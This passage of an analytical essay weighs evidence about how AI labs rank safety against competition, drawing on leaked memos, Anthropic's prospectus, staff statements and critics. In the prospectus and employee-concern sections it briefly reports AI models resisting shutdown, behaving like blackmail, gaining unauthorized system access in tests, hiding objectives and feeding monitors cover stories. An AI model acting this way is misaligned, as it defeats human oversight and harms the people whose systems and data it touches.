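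No one can measure what harm the draft would have done, because Congress didn't pass it. Six weeks later Amodei published the stronger principles of Part 2, and in December he wrote that federal rules should mainly be a minimum that states can exceed. The draft is therefore decent evidence of what Anthropic's lobbyists thought acceptable in early autumn, but rather poor evidence of a settled plan to weaken regulation, unless the company's next proposals to Congress resemble it.

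### What a list of acts can test

An act is evidence of a company's priorities only if a company with different priorities would have been less likely to do it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a lab that put safety first would have held back a model like Mythos 90% of the time, and that a lab that put winning first would have done so 30% of the time, to avoid blame for a wave of hacking. A reader who began by thinking the two kinds of lab equally probable should end up about 75% confident that Anthropic is the first kind, because the delay is three times as likely from such a lab. A reader who thought that almost any lab would have waited should hardly change their mind.

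By this standard, Calvin's first four items are weak. A lab that only wanted to win would buy all the computing power it could, but so would one that followed Amodei's strategy of setting an example as a leading lab. The items count against Anthropic only for someone who already rejects that strategy, and such lists can't easily show whether it works. In *Two Anthropics*, Dubach makes the same point about safety frameworks, which may look alike at competing labs because of shared regulatory pressure rather than because the labs copied Anthropic.

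A bigger problem is that Calvin and Amodei each chose the nine items on their own lists. A large company makes hundreds of important decisions a year, so a determined critic and a loyal chief executive could each fill a list about almost any lab. There is also no common unit for weighing a misleading letter against a late launch, so Amodei's claim that his list far outweighs Calvin's rests only on his judgement.

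A better method would be to choose the kind of decision first and then count every case. Someone could take all of Anthropic's frontier releases in a year and record whether safety work changed the date of each, or go through every revision of its safety policy and note which ones tightened a requirement and which loosened it. Anthropic would have to supply some of the dates, but neither side could leave out the cases that weakened its argument.

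The three mistakes that Amodei admits all favoured Anthropic, by playing down an incident, justifying the race or limiting the government's power. If honest mistakes were as likely to hurt the company as to help it, all three would help it one time in eight. That is suggestive at most, particularly as Calvin was looking for mistakes of this sort and had no reason to list cases where Anthropic was needlessly strict, as it may have been with its biology filters.

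A lab that put safety first and also believed in staying at the frontier would still do many of the things on Calvin's list, such as building chips, signing enormous contracts and sometimes writing a bad letter. The difference would be that it usually chose safety over speed when the two conflicted, even when the sacrifice was large, and replaced any promise that proved unworkable with one about as demanding. By this standard, Calvin's fifth item is the most troubling, because Anthropic replaced a commitment to slow down unilaterally with flexibility. It delayed training its next models in November anyway, but no promise obliges it to do so again.

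## Staff memos and a share prospectus

Anthropic's draft bill, written for a few congressional offices, was milder than Amodei's essays. Leaders of AI companies also write for employees, who have to carry out what a memo asks of them or quit, and for people who buy shares, who can sue over a prospectus. Four memos that reached the press between February 2025 and March 2026 give some idea of their writers' priorities. Anthropic filed its prospectus in October 2026.

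### Brin and Altman on beating competitors

In February 2025 Sergey Brin, who co-founded Google, wrote to hundreds of people in its DeepMind division. The New York Times reported the memo first, and the next day *Google's co-founder tells AI staff to stop "building nanny products"* printed it in full. Brin wrote that "the final race to AGI is afoot" and that Google could win it but would have to "turbocharge" its efforts. Fortune (2025) quotes him recommending that Gemini staff come in "at least every weekday". He called 60 hours a week "the sweet spot of productivity" and advised against working longer. He also wanted staff to stop building "nanny products", presumably ones that refuse too much or are overprotective of their users.

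Brin put winning first and was willing to accept longer hours and less cautious products. It is unclear how much safety he would have given up, because "nanny products" could mean very different things. The phrase could describe a chatbot that won't list the side effects of a common drug, which is a nuisance that can be fixed without endangering anyone. It could also describe one that refuses questions about nerve agents, and removing that restriction could put people in danger.

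Brin had no formal role at Google, according to a summary of *Google's co-founder tells AI staff to stop 'building nanny products'*, though he and Larry Page control most of the votes at its parent company. Hassabis, who runs Google's AI division, agreed publicly in September 2026 that AI development should slow down. The two men may simply disagree, so the contrast between their statements doesn't prove that Google tells its staff one thing and the public another.

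Altman's "code red" memo of 1 December 2025 was also a response to a competitor, as Google had just released a Gemini model that beat OpenAI's on standard tests. "We are at a critical time for ChatGPT," he wrote, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly declares ‘code red’* (2025), which relayed reports by the Wall Street Journal and The Information. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reports that he called for a "surge" to improve the chatbot. The rest of the coverage mostly paraphrases the memo. According to PPC Land, he postponed advertising, AI agents for health and shopping, and a personal assistant called Pulse.

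OpenAI had been counting on several of these projects for revenue to help it break even by 2030 (Fortune, 2025). So Altman put ChatGPT's lead ahead of income OpenAI could have had sooner. This choice helps in judging OpenAI's later statement that pausing training in September 2026 put it at a real competitive disadvantage. If his priorities hadn't changed by then, the company was giving up something he valued more than advertising revenue.

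The memo also shows that a delay isn't always a sign of caution. Altman put off OpenAI's autonomous agents to move people and resources to ChatGPT. These reporters mention no safety work among the things he delayed or protected, but they quote only a few phrases of the memo, so the omission is weak evidence. Eight days later, the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, said at a conference that a big part of the memo was about improving the models faster in the areas OpenAI had chosen, according to Fortune (2025).

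### Amodei on Gulf money and the Pentagon

In July 2025 Amodei told staff on Slack that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. WIRED obtained the message, and The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* quotes him admitting that the investment would "enrich dictators". He wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on". The American Bazaar also quotes him as writing, "I really wish we weren't in this position, but we are". It explains that Anthropic needed the money to stay competitive and had earlier turned down Saudi investment.

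The Decoder contrasted the message with Amodei's argument from the year before that democracies should set the terms on which powerful AI arrives. The two positions are compatible if the investors get a share of the profits and no say over the models. But a company that hopes its investors will invest again has a reason to go easy on them. In his essays since then, Amodei has come closest to commenting on the subject in a January 2026 footnote, where he allowed that there were arguments for building datacentres in undemocratic countries.

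Amodei ranks his priorities in the message roughly as he does in his essays, where staying in front also comes high. But in the message he says Anthropic will go ahead with something he calls a real downside. He is seldom that direct in public about his own compromises.

Another memo by Amodei, leaked in March 2026, followed a dispute between Anthropic and the US government. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for every lawful purpose, because that would have included domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) recounts that in February President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using the models, and that the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. After OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon, Amodei wrote to his staff that Altman's public statements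 were "straight up lies".

According to Fortune (2026), the memo annoyed several people who had been on Anthropic's side. They pointed out that many OpenAI employees had signed open letters supporting Anthropic's limits. Amodei apologized "for the tone", saying that he had written the memo within hours of a chaotic series of announcements and that it didn't reflect his "careful or considered views". His apology left unclear whether he still thought Altman had lied.

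Anthropic's refusal is much better evidence of its priorities than the memo. A month after Amodei set out similar limits in his January essay, the company held to them even though it stood to lose its government customers. The refusal also led to a long lawsuit, in which a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August. An appeals panel upheld the supply-chain label in September, and the company has asked the full court to rehear the case. Because the dispute is about how customers use a model, it shows only that Anthropic will give up revenue over certain uses, not whether it would build its next model more slowly.

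### What leaks leave out

These memos are public because someone chose to leak them and someone else thought them worth publishing. An instruction to spend another month on testing would make a dull story, so leaked memos probably contain more conflict and embarrassment than ordinary ones. Companies also differ in how severely they punish leaking. Around the time of Brin's memo, Meta had fired about 20 employees for sharing internal information. The lack of a comparable memo from Zuckerberg may therefore mean only that Meta's staff are more afraid to leak.

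Paraphrases of the memo add further errors. Bloomberg reported that Altman hadn't said exactly which fixes to ChatGPT should come first, while SiliconANGLE listed speed, reliability and personalization. PPC Land wrote that he was directing "all company resources" to the chatbot, which seems unlikely for a company that was also developing a new reasoning model. Someone could cite PPC Land to argue that OpenAI had dropped everything else, including safety, but the words quoted from the memo don't support that claim.

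Amodei may have expected his message about the Gulf to leak. It would have served quite well as a public statement, since it admitted the awkward part before critics could expose it. His memo about OpenAI is harder to explain as written with a leak in mind, because it lost him sympathy and he had to apologize. A leaked remark that hurts its author is generally more likely to be candid than one that flatters him, but a candid remark may still be wrong, particularly if he wrote it in anger.

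Each of these memos deals with a particular decision. A hospital manager who tells all staff to help clear a backlog in the emergency department hasn't decided that cancer patients matter less. Altman's memo covered a bad few weeks for ChatGPT, and Brin was trying to get people to work more, which calls for words like "turbocharge". Neither had to say what he would do if a test suggested that the next model was dangerous.

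### What Anthropic told investors about catastrophe

Anthropic filed its registration statement, or S-1, on 26 October 2026. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) counted 69,800 words in its risk section, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. Anthropic warns there that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also reports that AI models, including its own, have behaved in ways that resemble blackmail and have tried to resist being shut down.

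Some of the less dramatic warnings are more informative. According to Nolan, Anthropic tells investors that its models write much of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that work or the training of later models. The company also says that models have become better at hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result". It adds that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the company's admission that its safeguards "are incomplete" and that people have already got round them.

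These are serious disclosures to make to potential investors. But Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, points out that the company presents every harm as a possible cost to itself. For example, it mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of workers' skills. He wants Anthropic to publish a second document on the harm its products might do to everyone else. That is a reasonable request of a company with a public mission, but the law doesn't require a prospectus to cover this, so the omissions don't show that Anthropic is indifferent to those harms.

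### The penalty for misleading investors

The Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers sue over errors in a registration statement, but only errors about material facts, meaning those that a reasonable investor would probably think important. The company is liable even for an honest mistake. The executives who signed the statement, the directors and the banks that sold the shares are liable too, unless they can show that they investigated properly and had good reason to believe it was true. Anyone who lies in the statement can go to prison for up to five years.

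Anthropic sold its shares at $83, above its planned range of $70 to $78, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). If the price fell to $50, a buyer who sued over a false statement could claim up to $33 a share, minus any part of the fall that Anthropic could prove had another cause. The company raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), so claims from all buyers could then total about $32 billion.

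Lawyers make the list of dangers so long because leaving one out might cost the company billions, and adding it takes only a paragraph. An investor who was warned about a danger will also struggle to argue that the company misled them, and judges often dismiss complaints about a forecast if specific warnings came with it. The Securities and Exchange Commission discourages generic warnings and asks for a two-page summary whenever a risk section runs past 15 pages, but these sections are still very long.

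The comparison with Meta exaggerates how unusual Anthropic is, especially as Meta went public in 2012. Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers and poses no obvious existential risk, is second on Mills's chart with 50,400 words. Anthropic's warnings don't seem to have deterred investors, who paid more than the planned price.

A company's statements about past events deserve more trust. In a 2021 case against Google's parent company, a federal appeals court held that a business can mislead investors by describing something that has already happened as a mere possibility. Anthropic discloses that four of its models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. One used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed settings and looked at someone's personal information.

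Anthropic also says in the prospectus that it found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks. In its own analysis of such incidents, it had blamed, among other things, a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Both can be true, because a model can do a lot of damage while pursuing exactly its assigned task. But an investor who read only the prospectus might conclude that the models' values had little to do with the incidents.

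Anthropic also warns investors that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation". If a customer's system were badly damaged, a lawyer could quote Amodei's essays to show that the company knew of the danger. Publishing such warnings is therefore a little riskier for Anthropic than it seems, which makes them slightly better evidence of what Amodei believes than they would otherwise be.

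### Two passages beside the essays

In January 2026 Amodei wrote in his own name that destructive behaviour in a very capable AI system would be enough for "existential danger". Nolan notes that Amodei has also put the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%. In the matching sentence of the prospectus, Anthropic writes that concerns have been raised "both within our organization" and by researchers, regulators and others that sufficiently advanced AI could threaten humanity if it lacks appropriate safeguards. Anthropic does not say in that sentence whether its management shares the concern, or how likely management thinks the outcome is.

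Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complained that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and that it plays down the danger considerably. He is right about extinction, but Anthropic is more direct about lesser disasters, writing that "there is a risk" of AI systems taking harmful actions "at scale without human intervention".

The passages about benefits differ in a similar way. In 2024 Amodei gave figures for what he hoped AI would achieve, such as a fall of 95% or more in cancer within about a decade of powerful AI. Anthropic tells investors that AI, "if managed well", could "bring cures for major diseases within reach" and "greatly increase economic growth rates". That passage gives no figures or dates. In the investor video that accompanied the sale, Amodei spoke of an "age of miracles", which sounds grander but would be just as hard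 to disprove.

The risk of being sued over its predictions would explain why Anthropic left out the numbers, both hopeful and frightening. It doesn't fully explain why the company writes "We believe" when it predicts that abundant AI will transform every sector of the economy, but attributes the fear of extinction to people with concerns. Anthropic could have written that its chief executive considers such a catastrophe possible, since he has said so in public many times. A company trying to sell shares has an obvious reason to endorse the hopeful prediction more fully than the fear.

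Before the filing came out, The State of AI predicted that Anthropic would describe catastrophic risk in more familiar language, because securities rules are written as if losing money were the worst possible outcome. It also said the company would be exposed if it disclosed too little, since Evan Hubinger, one of its alignment leads, had already described the danger publicly. The filing nevertheless used the word "existential", and its reference to concerns "within our organization" may be partly due to employees like Hubinger, whom a plaintiff's lawyer could easily have quoted.

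### Mission, profit and control

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states on its cover that the company must balance investors' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. This is a weaker duty than putting that purpose first. It would allow directors to delay a profitable model for the sake of safety, but it would usually also allow them to release it.

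Delaware law makes the duty hard to enforce. A court will generally accept the directors' decision if they were well informed, had no conflict of interest and chose something a person of sound judgement could approve. Only shareholders can sue over the balance, and they need to hold 2% of the stock or, at a listed company, at least $2 million worth. Someone harmed by an AI system couldn't sue Anthropic for breaching this duty.

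Anthropic's main answer is its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees get votes but no profits. The company says on the prospectus cover that the trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the board. But Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, reports that the trust directly elects three of the seven directors and other shareholders elect another three. The trust nominates the seventh, but can't appoint or remove that person without the consent of a committee that the founders will probably control. Stavros Gadinis, a Berkeley law professor, told Ortutay that the trustees might therefore be unable to remove a majority, and that they don't make everyday decisions.

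The founders also hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters that go to shareholders. This protects the mission from outside investors, who could not vote in a board that cared only about profit, but it protects the mission much less from the founders. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. How Anthropic ranks safety thus depends mainly on what the seven founders want, so Amodei's personal views matter more to investors than most chief executives' views do. Anthropic lists his reputation among its business risks.

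### Competition and the room to slow down

According to Mills, Anthropic tells investors that its success depends largely on having the best frontier models, and that this could conflict with safety. Capabilities might then "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" the measures that should go with them. Amodei made the same point in September but concluded that companies should slow down. A prospectus is not meant to argue for such a conclusion, and Anthropic presents the problem there as one risk among others.

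Mowshowitz goes further, reading the filing to mean that recursive self-improvement is the core of Anthropic's business plan and that the company claims it will lose to its competitors without it. Six weeks earlier, Amodei had written that companies should pursue this very carefully, "if at all". If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic told investors it needed a technique that Amodei had publicly said the industry might have to do without. Amodei could defend both statements by pointing out that a company may need the technique only because its competitors have it, which is why he wants a law that binds them all.

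Mowshowitz also concluded from the filing that, apart from accepting embedded evaluators, Anthropic would not slow down unless the whole industry did. Five weeks later, the company announced that it was delaying its next training run on its own. The prospectus had made Anthropic look less willing to sacrifice speed than it turned out to be. Mowshowitz had already suspected that the company was playing down its willingness to make sacrifices for safety in order to sound like a normal business. A promise to slow down would also have been risky because investors can sue over statements in a prospectus.

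The filing contains better evidence about how long such restraint could last. Mills puts Anthropic's computing commitments at $750 billion, and some of the contracts require minimum payments whether or not Anthropic has enough customers. Missing certain payments could put the company in default on other agreements and endanger its access to computers. A six-week delay would do little to threaten that access, because Anthropic can keep serving its existing models, but a year without a better model might if customers left for a competitor that hadn't waited.

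## How employees and outside readers infer priorities

Employees are best placed to check a chief executive's essay because they know which safety tests ran late, how their managers responded, and which teams got the computing power they asked for. In 2026 more than a thousand of them signed a statement, one resigned publicly, and others talked to reporters. They mostly agreed with their leaders about the danger, but several doubted that the companies would put safety first if it meant falling behind.

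### The staff statement of July 2026

In July, employees of the frontier labs published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement about AI that does AI research. An earlier copy lists 1,171 signatories, and by September there were 1,386. They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They added that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing frontier AI development, but did not ask their own employers to slow down.

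Company leaders also signed the statement, including Amodei, Kaplan, Pachocki, OpenAI's research chief Mark Chen and Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg. When Amodei published his plan in September, he named its goal after the statement and linked to it. He and Pachocki went further than the statement, because they wanted limits on development as well as the tools for setting them. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, had commented under the statement that he would like labs to start designing such tools voluntarily, before the government got involved. Amodei's commitment to embedded evaluators was a small step of that kind.

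Researchers were worried well before these essays appeared. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (10 August 2026) quotes a source describing "a lot of real concern internally right now from researchers" after the Hugging Face break-in. The leaders may have come to share their staff's concern, or both may have been reacting to the same incident. Either way, it is hard to believe that a publicity department made up the alarm.

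Signing is weaker evidence than it seems from the number of signatures. An employee takes little risk by signing something the chief executive has also signed, and at Anthropic refusing may have been more awkward. The companies also employ many thousands of people, and those who disagreed had no opposing statement to sign.

The signatures from Meta are more informative. Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta AI, signed, commenting that AI is progressing at a rate society might not be ready for. So did Summer Yue, Meta's director of alignment and risk. Within weeks, Zuckerberg published his long letter warning against falling behind. Someone who read only that letter would not have guessed that his chief scientist had asked for a way to slow down.

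Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, came closest to describing how the companies rank safety. He wrote that going slower would give people much-needed time, "but no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally", a claim that includes his own employer. Nobody had stopped for good, but OpenAI did pause some training after security failures, so he was slightly too pessimistic if he meant pauses of any length.

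### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years of research on training models, first at OpenAI and for the last four months at Anthropic. He announced it in seven posts on X, which had 169 million views within a week, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing to self-improving superintelligence.

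He criticized OpenAI and Anthropic for different reasons. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, quotes him as writing that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He wrote that Anthropic's staff understand the stakes but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they think no competitor would be as responsible.

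Coxon's charge is much narrower than hypocrisy. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, notes that he never called the safety work fake, but thought it was inadequate given the pressure around it. He also thought private companies should not decide alone whether to develop such systems. He told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He feared that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. He also said that what sometimes felt like excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China could help justify pushing ahead.

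Coxon gave up money to say this. Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) reports that he left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested. If he had wanted to profit from hype about Anthropic, he would have waited until they vested in November. He still owns equity in OpenAI, so he has some stake in the industry, but he criticized OpenAI at least as harshly as Anthropic.

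Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes a post in which he wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private. If that is true, the leaders' essays understate how worried they are. This is one person's account of private conversations, and he had been at Anthropic only four months.

Two current Anthropic employees supported much of what Coxon said. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct and that he personally put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was doing what it could, but said it had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that researchers have only methods that can "nudge AIs towards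 better behavior". He added that more senior employees are generally more concerned.

Hubinger's reply is unusually good evidence because he could have kept quiet, and he contradicted something the company would probably like customers to believe. He also defended his employer's efforts, so he is unlikely to have been acting on a grudge. His estimate is still a personal judgement, and nobody can check a probability of extinction against a track record.

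Amodei then said, as paddo quotes him, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him". Paddo concludes that the disagreement was never about the facts, which seems right as far as the danger goes. Amodei and Coxon both thought AI might kill a great many people and that competition was making this more likely. Yet Amodei ran a company that kept building it, while Coxon left the industry. So knowing that someone sincerely fears AI isn't enough to tell a reader whether he would keep building it or leave.

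### Who joins and why

Amodei offers his recruits as evidence that employees take Anthropic's safety practices seriously. In Part 2 he writes that the company has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom joined because of a responsible practice. He uses this to argue that competitors copy such practices, but it is also relevant to whether staff believe the company.

A chief executive's statement that employees joined because the company puts safety first shows that some people believed this when they signed their contracts. At that point they had mostly seen the company from outside, like everybody else, and the person reporting their reasons is the one who hired them.

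Such people's later decisions are more telling. When a company breaks a safety promise, recruits who joined for its safety practices lose their reason for being there, unlike those who joined for the money. Their departures would therefore be an early sign that an essay no longer matched the work. For years this evidence favoured Anthropic. Nolan noted in September that most public resignations over safety had been aimed at OpenAI, and that Anthropic had largely avoided them. By the end of November Nolan was reporting that several prominent safety researchers had broken with Anthropic in recent months, some arguing that it had pushed the whole industry closer to recursive self-improvement.

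A company that employs more people who care about safety will tend to have more of them resign in protest, even if it behaves no worse. A fair comparison would therefore need the number of safety staff at each company, the share who left, and their reasons, which neither company publishes.

### The doubts reported on 24 November

Eleven weeks after Coxon's posts, the doubts had spread from future systems to existing ones. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies, who said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. Those models had been difficult or impossible to contain in some internal tests, and some had given monitors a "cover story" instead of their real reasoning.

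Some sources thought researchers could fix the problem, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. There was also debate about keeping future frontier models for internal use only. That would satisfy people who mainly fear misuse by customers, but it wouldn't help much if a model escaped from its developer, and the developer could still use the model to build the next one.

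Researchers and other employees told Mills they feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several said that executives had become out of touch with how severe the risks were. This is hard to reconcile with what Marks wrote in September, that the most senior people worry most. The executives may have feared superintelligence in general but worried too little about their current models. An executive could also be very worried and still approve a launch, which colleagues could see as being out of touch. Marks was also describing his impression of AI developers generally, while Mills's sources came from two companies and she doesn't say which of them complained about their executives.

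OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might hold back even if that put it at a disadvantage. The spokesperson added that Anthropic had delayed pretraining a recent model to allow more security work. Six days later, Amodei announced a six-week delay. The spokesperson was probably referring to the same delay, in which case Anthropic had decided on it before the article came out.

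Anonymous sources have limits as evidence. Upset people are more likely to talk to reporters, "many" could mean thirty people or five hundred, and a source familiar with a debate may not have taken part in it. But the fears in the article concern specific unreleased models that these sources may have worked with, and the leaders wrote very little about those models in their essays.

Mills also quotes Anthropic's alignment lead, who wrote when he publicly shared Amodei's essay in September that "the speed of development is quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". Anthropic evidently lets some of its senior safety people be blunt, which makes their public support for the company's strategy a bit more credible than it would be at a company where such a remark would end a career.

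### The case that leaders mean what they write

Outside the labs, people read the same essays and disagree about why the leaders write them. Karpf observed that nobody can read Amodei neutrally. Readers see a responsible warning if they already think of him as the good AI executive, and more huckstering if they think he is a huckster. One way around this is to work out what we would expect to see if each view of his motives were true, and then check for it.

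In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander makes the most thorough case that AI company leaders are sincere. He reasons that if they believe their warnings, we should expect to find that they gave similar ones before they had anything to sell, and that people with nothing to sell are worried too.

Alexander finds good evidence of both. In October 2013, when he had no job in technology, Amodei debated with Yudkowsky and others about the strategy for preventing a disaster with superintelligent AI. The transcript runs to 62 pages. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that the company's safety team was himself and one colleague, with a third person on the way. He was already worried that companies would race each other and neglect safety, and he hoped they could cooperate. His September 2026 plan has a good deal in common with those views.

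Like Amodei, Altman and Zuckerberg held roughly their present opinions about the danger before their companies had their present strategies. Altman wrote on his blog in February 2015, before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. Zuckerberg, who disagrees with Amodei, said in 2017 that people who talk up doomsday scenarios were being "pretty irresponsible", and in his letter of August 2026 he still treats concentrated power as the bigger danger.

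Alexander also cites people with less to sell, starting with a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, who had presented papers at large AI conferences. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would lead to human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe, and 72% wanted safety research to get more priority. People who worry about AI may be more willing to answer a survey about it, so the true figures could be lower. He also cites Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning. The third, Yann LeCun, says he isn't worried, and runs an AI company. Hinton is somewhat less independent than Alexander suggests, since he worked at Google until 2023, but he left to speak freely and has warned about AI ever since.

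Agreement among outsiders shows that the warnings are reasonable. It doesn't show that any particular executive believes them, because someone can repeat a reasonable warning without believing it. But if half the field thinks there is a serious chance of catastrophe, readers don't need to assume a hidden motive to explain why the head of an AI company thinks so too.

Alexander's history is less reassuring about how the leaders act on their beliefs. In 2017 Amodei hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Hedley proposed a coalition of labs that would eventually coordinate with an international body. By Hedley's account, which Alexander takes from the New Yorker, Brockman kept asking how OpenAI could raise more money and win. Hedley may not be a neutral witness, since Amodei hired him. Still, when Brockman signed a post about limiting superintelligence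 nine years later, readers judging whether he meant it should have considered his earlier priorities too.

### Marketing and regulatory capture

In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, wrote on X that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was responding to an essay by Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, about being afraid of the systems he was helping to build. Other critics think the warnings are advertising, because a system powerful enough to destroy humanity would also be capable of doing office work, or that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI is already doing. According to a commentary on 凤凰网, Musk dismissed an Anthropic researcher's warning about extinction as a "psy op" a few days before he publicly agreed with Amodei that the industry should slow down.

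A company's commercial interests can shape which of its sincere opinions it publishes and when, so critics don't have to prove that anyone is lying. In June 2026, The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* described a fortnight in which both companies published warnings that AI was advancing faster than regulation, while also releasing their most powerful models so far, offering free tools to developers and filing confidential papers to go public.

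The commentary on 凤凰网 argues that Anthropic might well want everyone else to slow down because its own revenue growth is slowing. Its annualized revenue rose by about $17 billion between April and May, $13 billion in the following month and $5 billion in the month after that. The author doesn't take this as proof of bad faith, and suggests that the danger ahead may be real and that Anthropic may also be trying to make its lead permanent.

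These coincidences are weaker evidence than they seem. The big labs release something important nearly every month, so almost any essay will appear close to a launch. Anthropic was also not in much trouble in July. Growth of 8% a month, if it continued, would multiply revenue by about two and a half in a year.

Amodei held the same fears in 2013, eight years before Anthropic existed, unaffiliated researchers share them, and Coxon walked away from his shares. This history is a bigger problem for Sacks, because it is hard to explain if Anthropic invented its fears to win favourable rules. Axios' reporters had also been talking with dozens of people inside the companies for months and found them increasingly frightened, which would be hard to fake. Alexander adds that such a plot would be incredibly dumb, and his argument has some merit. Few marketing departments would want the protest that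 took place on the day Anthropic's shares began trading, when more than 100 people stood outside its San Francisco headquarters demanding a ban on recursive self-improvement and Coxon spoke to them.

The capture theory explains policy proposals better than it explains fears. It predicts that Anthropic will support rules that hurt its competitors more than itself. The October draft bill, which was weakest where somebody would have had to overrule Anthropic, fits that fairly well. Amodei's later request for a law that would let the government halt his company's training doesn't.

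Under the advertising theory, a frightening announcement should please investors and raise the share price. At first sight, the market's response on 30 November, the day of Part 2, fits this prediction very well. Anthropic's shares rose 7% in the first few minutes and closed up 15.86% at $106.45, their highest close since the listing (정, 2026, *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승*). The company was worth $190 billion more than on the previous trading day.

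But the shares had already gained 10.98% in the session before the essay, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, gives their first trading price as $111.50, and five days later they had dropped below the $83 that buyers paid in the share sale. 정 mentions bargain hunters as one likely cause of the rebound. So more than a third of the rise over those two sessions came before Amodei published Part 2, and even afterwards the shares stood below their first trading price.

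Shares in security companies also jumped that day. Cloudflare gained 11.9% and Palo Alto Networks 10.1%, though neither had delayed a model. Reuters had reported that Anthropic found a weakness in encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. That discovery may also have led investors to buy Anthropic, since it suggested that the company's technology was further ahead than they had thought.

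A different day could just as easily be used to argue the opposite, that investors dislike danger. *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time* (Dina, 2026) dates that fall to 24 November, the day Mills reported that employees thought the strongest models too dangerous to release. But this evidence would be equally weak, because technology shares fell for most of November.

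### Karpf on interest and incentive

Dave Karpf, who has analyzed technology executives' manifestos for years, thinks the argument about sincerity misses the point. He believes that Amodei has a conscience and means what he writes, though he doesn't believe the same of Altman or Musk. But in his view Amodei's concern "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions". In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf argues that Amodei's moral concerns and his self-interest cannot be aligned, so nobody should rely on the AI industry to restrain itself.

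On this account, it makes little difference whether Amodei or any other chief executive is kind or frightened, because a large company rewards people for making it grow. An executive who kept choosing caution would lose customers, staff and eventually influence, and less cautious people would lead the field. Karpf wants the government to hold companies liable when their products hack websites, with penalties heavy enough that slowing down would be in the companies' own interest.

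Karpf applies the argument to embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to bank supervisors, but Karpf replies that bank supervisors matter only because a government can back them with large fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000, and an evaluator who worked among Anthropic's staff with the same skills for a fifth of that salary would eventually apply for a job there. Karpf compares this to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books while Enron was one of its best clients. Evaluators who can't stop the company can still be useful, for instance by publishing what they find, but it would be naive to ignore the incentive created by better-paid jobs at the company.

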